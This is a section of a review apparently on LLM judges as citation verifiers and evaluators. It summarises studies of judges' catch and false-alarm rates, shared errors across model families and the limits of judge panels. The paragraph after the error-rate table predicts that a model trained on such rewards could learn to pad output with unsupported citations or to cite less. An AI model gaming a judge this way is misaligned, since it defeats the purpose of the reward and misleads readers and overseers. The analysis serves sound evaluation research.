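The direction of a judge's errors matters more when its verdicts become training rewards. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight judges for this purpose. They started with a long report on 25 topics, in which each claim cited a web page, and altered about 60% of the claims or their sources. One altered claim is that a Taylor series is a finite sum, but the textbook page it cites says the sum is infinite. Each judge decided whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim for 624 pairs of claims and citations, making 1,248 decisions in total.

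These errors were planted, and none of the judges had to decide whether a source existed. A program did this by checking whether the web address worked, so it would pass an invented title attached to a working link, as in some of the NeurIPS fabrications.

On support, the judges' F1 scores ran from 0.649 to 0.750, and their confidence intervals all overlapped. The spread was wider on relevance, where GPT-5-mini, one of the cheapest judges, came first with 0.908 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 last with 0.700. Leung and colleagues conclude that developers don't need the most expensive model for this task. They also warn that judges with similar F1 scores differed substantially in their two error rates. (They call a bad citation that the judge accepts a false positive. In this report's terms it is a miss.)

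The size of the difference follows from the published scores. Leung and colleagues' F1 treats a good citation as the positive case. They also report Cohen's κ, another measure of agreement corrected for chance. If g is the share of citations that are good, the share that a judge accepts is

g(F1 − κ) / [(1 − F1) + (1 − κ)(2g − 1)].

The sources supported 18.4% of the claims, so g = 0.184. Both error rates can then be calculated from the share of claims accepted. The table shows these rates for two pairs of judges with almost identical F1 scores on support.

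| Judge | F1 | Unsupported citations rejected (catch rate) | Supported citations rejected (false-alarm rate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 86% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.670 | 98% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.724 | 90% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.726 | 97% | 37% |

GPT-5.4-mini accepts about one in seven unsupported citations. If a developer rewarded a model for every citation this judge accepted, the model could gain by adding more unsupported ones, especially if it learned which kinds the judge accepts. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts only about one in fifty, but it also rejects almost half of the good citations. If each rejection carried a penalty, the model might learn to cite less. These are predictions, since the judges scored a fixed report rather than a model in training.

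The answer key came partly from models. Six models voted on each decision, and a human reviewer checked the result. The models were unanimous on 870 decisions and split on 378. On the split decisions, individual models matched the reviewer's final label 38% to 85% of the time on relevance and 43% to 67% of the time on support. The reviewer also confirmed the unanimous decisions, but someone who knows that six models agree may be less likely to object than someone who labels blind, as Naboulsi did.

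Two of the eight judges, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the six models that voted on the labels. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on support, but its lead was within the margin of error. GPT-5-mini came first on relevance. It also did best on the relevance decisions where the vote was split and a person settled the label, so its lead probably isn't just a product of the voting.

### When judges agree with each other

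Judges can be unanimous and still be wrong, as Kohli's nine judges sometimes were. Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, studied this with data from a 2025 competition in which systems debated a simulated user, using arguments retrieved from a database. Six models from three companies judged the systems' responses on four criteria, which were quantity (giving the right amount of information), quality (roughly, truthfulness), relation (relevance) and manner (clarity). The competition's official annotators marked whether each response met each criterion.

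The judges agreed strongly with each other, and most strongly within model families. The average correlation was 0.84 between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.77 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Family only partly explains the agreement, because correlations across all six judges ranged from about 0.65 to 0.91 on every criterion except manner.

Despite this agreement, the judges weren't accurate. On quality, the six judges had F1 scores between 0.21 and 0.29, below the 0.38 that the competition's baseline got, apparently by answering yes to everything. The annotators marked about 24% of responses as meeting the criterion, but they agreed with only 15% to 18% of each judge's yes answers, so picking responses at random would have been right more often.

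In one debate, the system was supposed to challenge a user who argued that photographs from space prove the Earth is round. Instead, it argued the user's side, replying that measurements and star positions also prove it. All six judges passed this response on all four criteria, while the annotators failed it on every one.

The judges may have agreed partly because they lacked the same information. The prompt that Miyaguchi and Johnston print gives them the topic and the exchange but not the retrieved arguments, so they could assess truthfulness only from memory and from how the response read. The annotators may also have understood the criterion differently. They gave a simple baseline debater a perfect score on quality and GPT-4.1 only 17%, which suggests that they rewarded staying close to the retrieved text. Some of the apparent errors may therefore come from different definitions.

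The debaters had instructions not to include specific citations, so the study can't show how judges treat fabricated ones. Among judges without search, though, a fake that looks plausible to one will probably look plausible to the others.

Choosing judges from different companies may not solve this. In 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law, Manrique and colleagues found that models' answers clustered by ability rather than by developer. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Some of this similarity is unavoidable because accurate models must often give the same answer, but the models also shared mistakes. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's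 90.5%.

Judges that score answers also share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one judge made on HealthBench, a benchmark of answers to health questions. Three language-model judges repeated 55.8% of those wrong verdicts, compared with 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. On the 12 errors that the first judge made with the most confidence, they gave the same wrong verdict 32 times out of 36, compared with about 10 expected if their errors were independent.

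As in Kohli's main experiment, panels gained little over the best single judge. The combined verdict of these three judges never beat the best of them, although that judge had an advantage because it was chosen on the same data. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small models judge whether answers are correct. The best of ten three-judge panels scored 89.61%, 0.06 points above the best judge alone.

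Miyaguchi and Johnston tried two ways to improve a panel of judges. First, they added judges built on a small Llama model, whose scores correlated at only 0.17 to 0.27 with those of the six larger models, but these judges were also weaker. Second, they estimated each judge's accuracy from the pattern of votes and discounted agreement between related judges. On quality, the correlation between those estimates and the judges' official scores rose from 0.22 to 0.29. Discounting repeated votes makes a panel's agreement less misleading, but it can't add evidence that none of the judges had.
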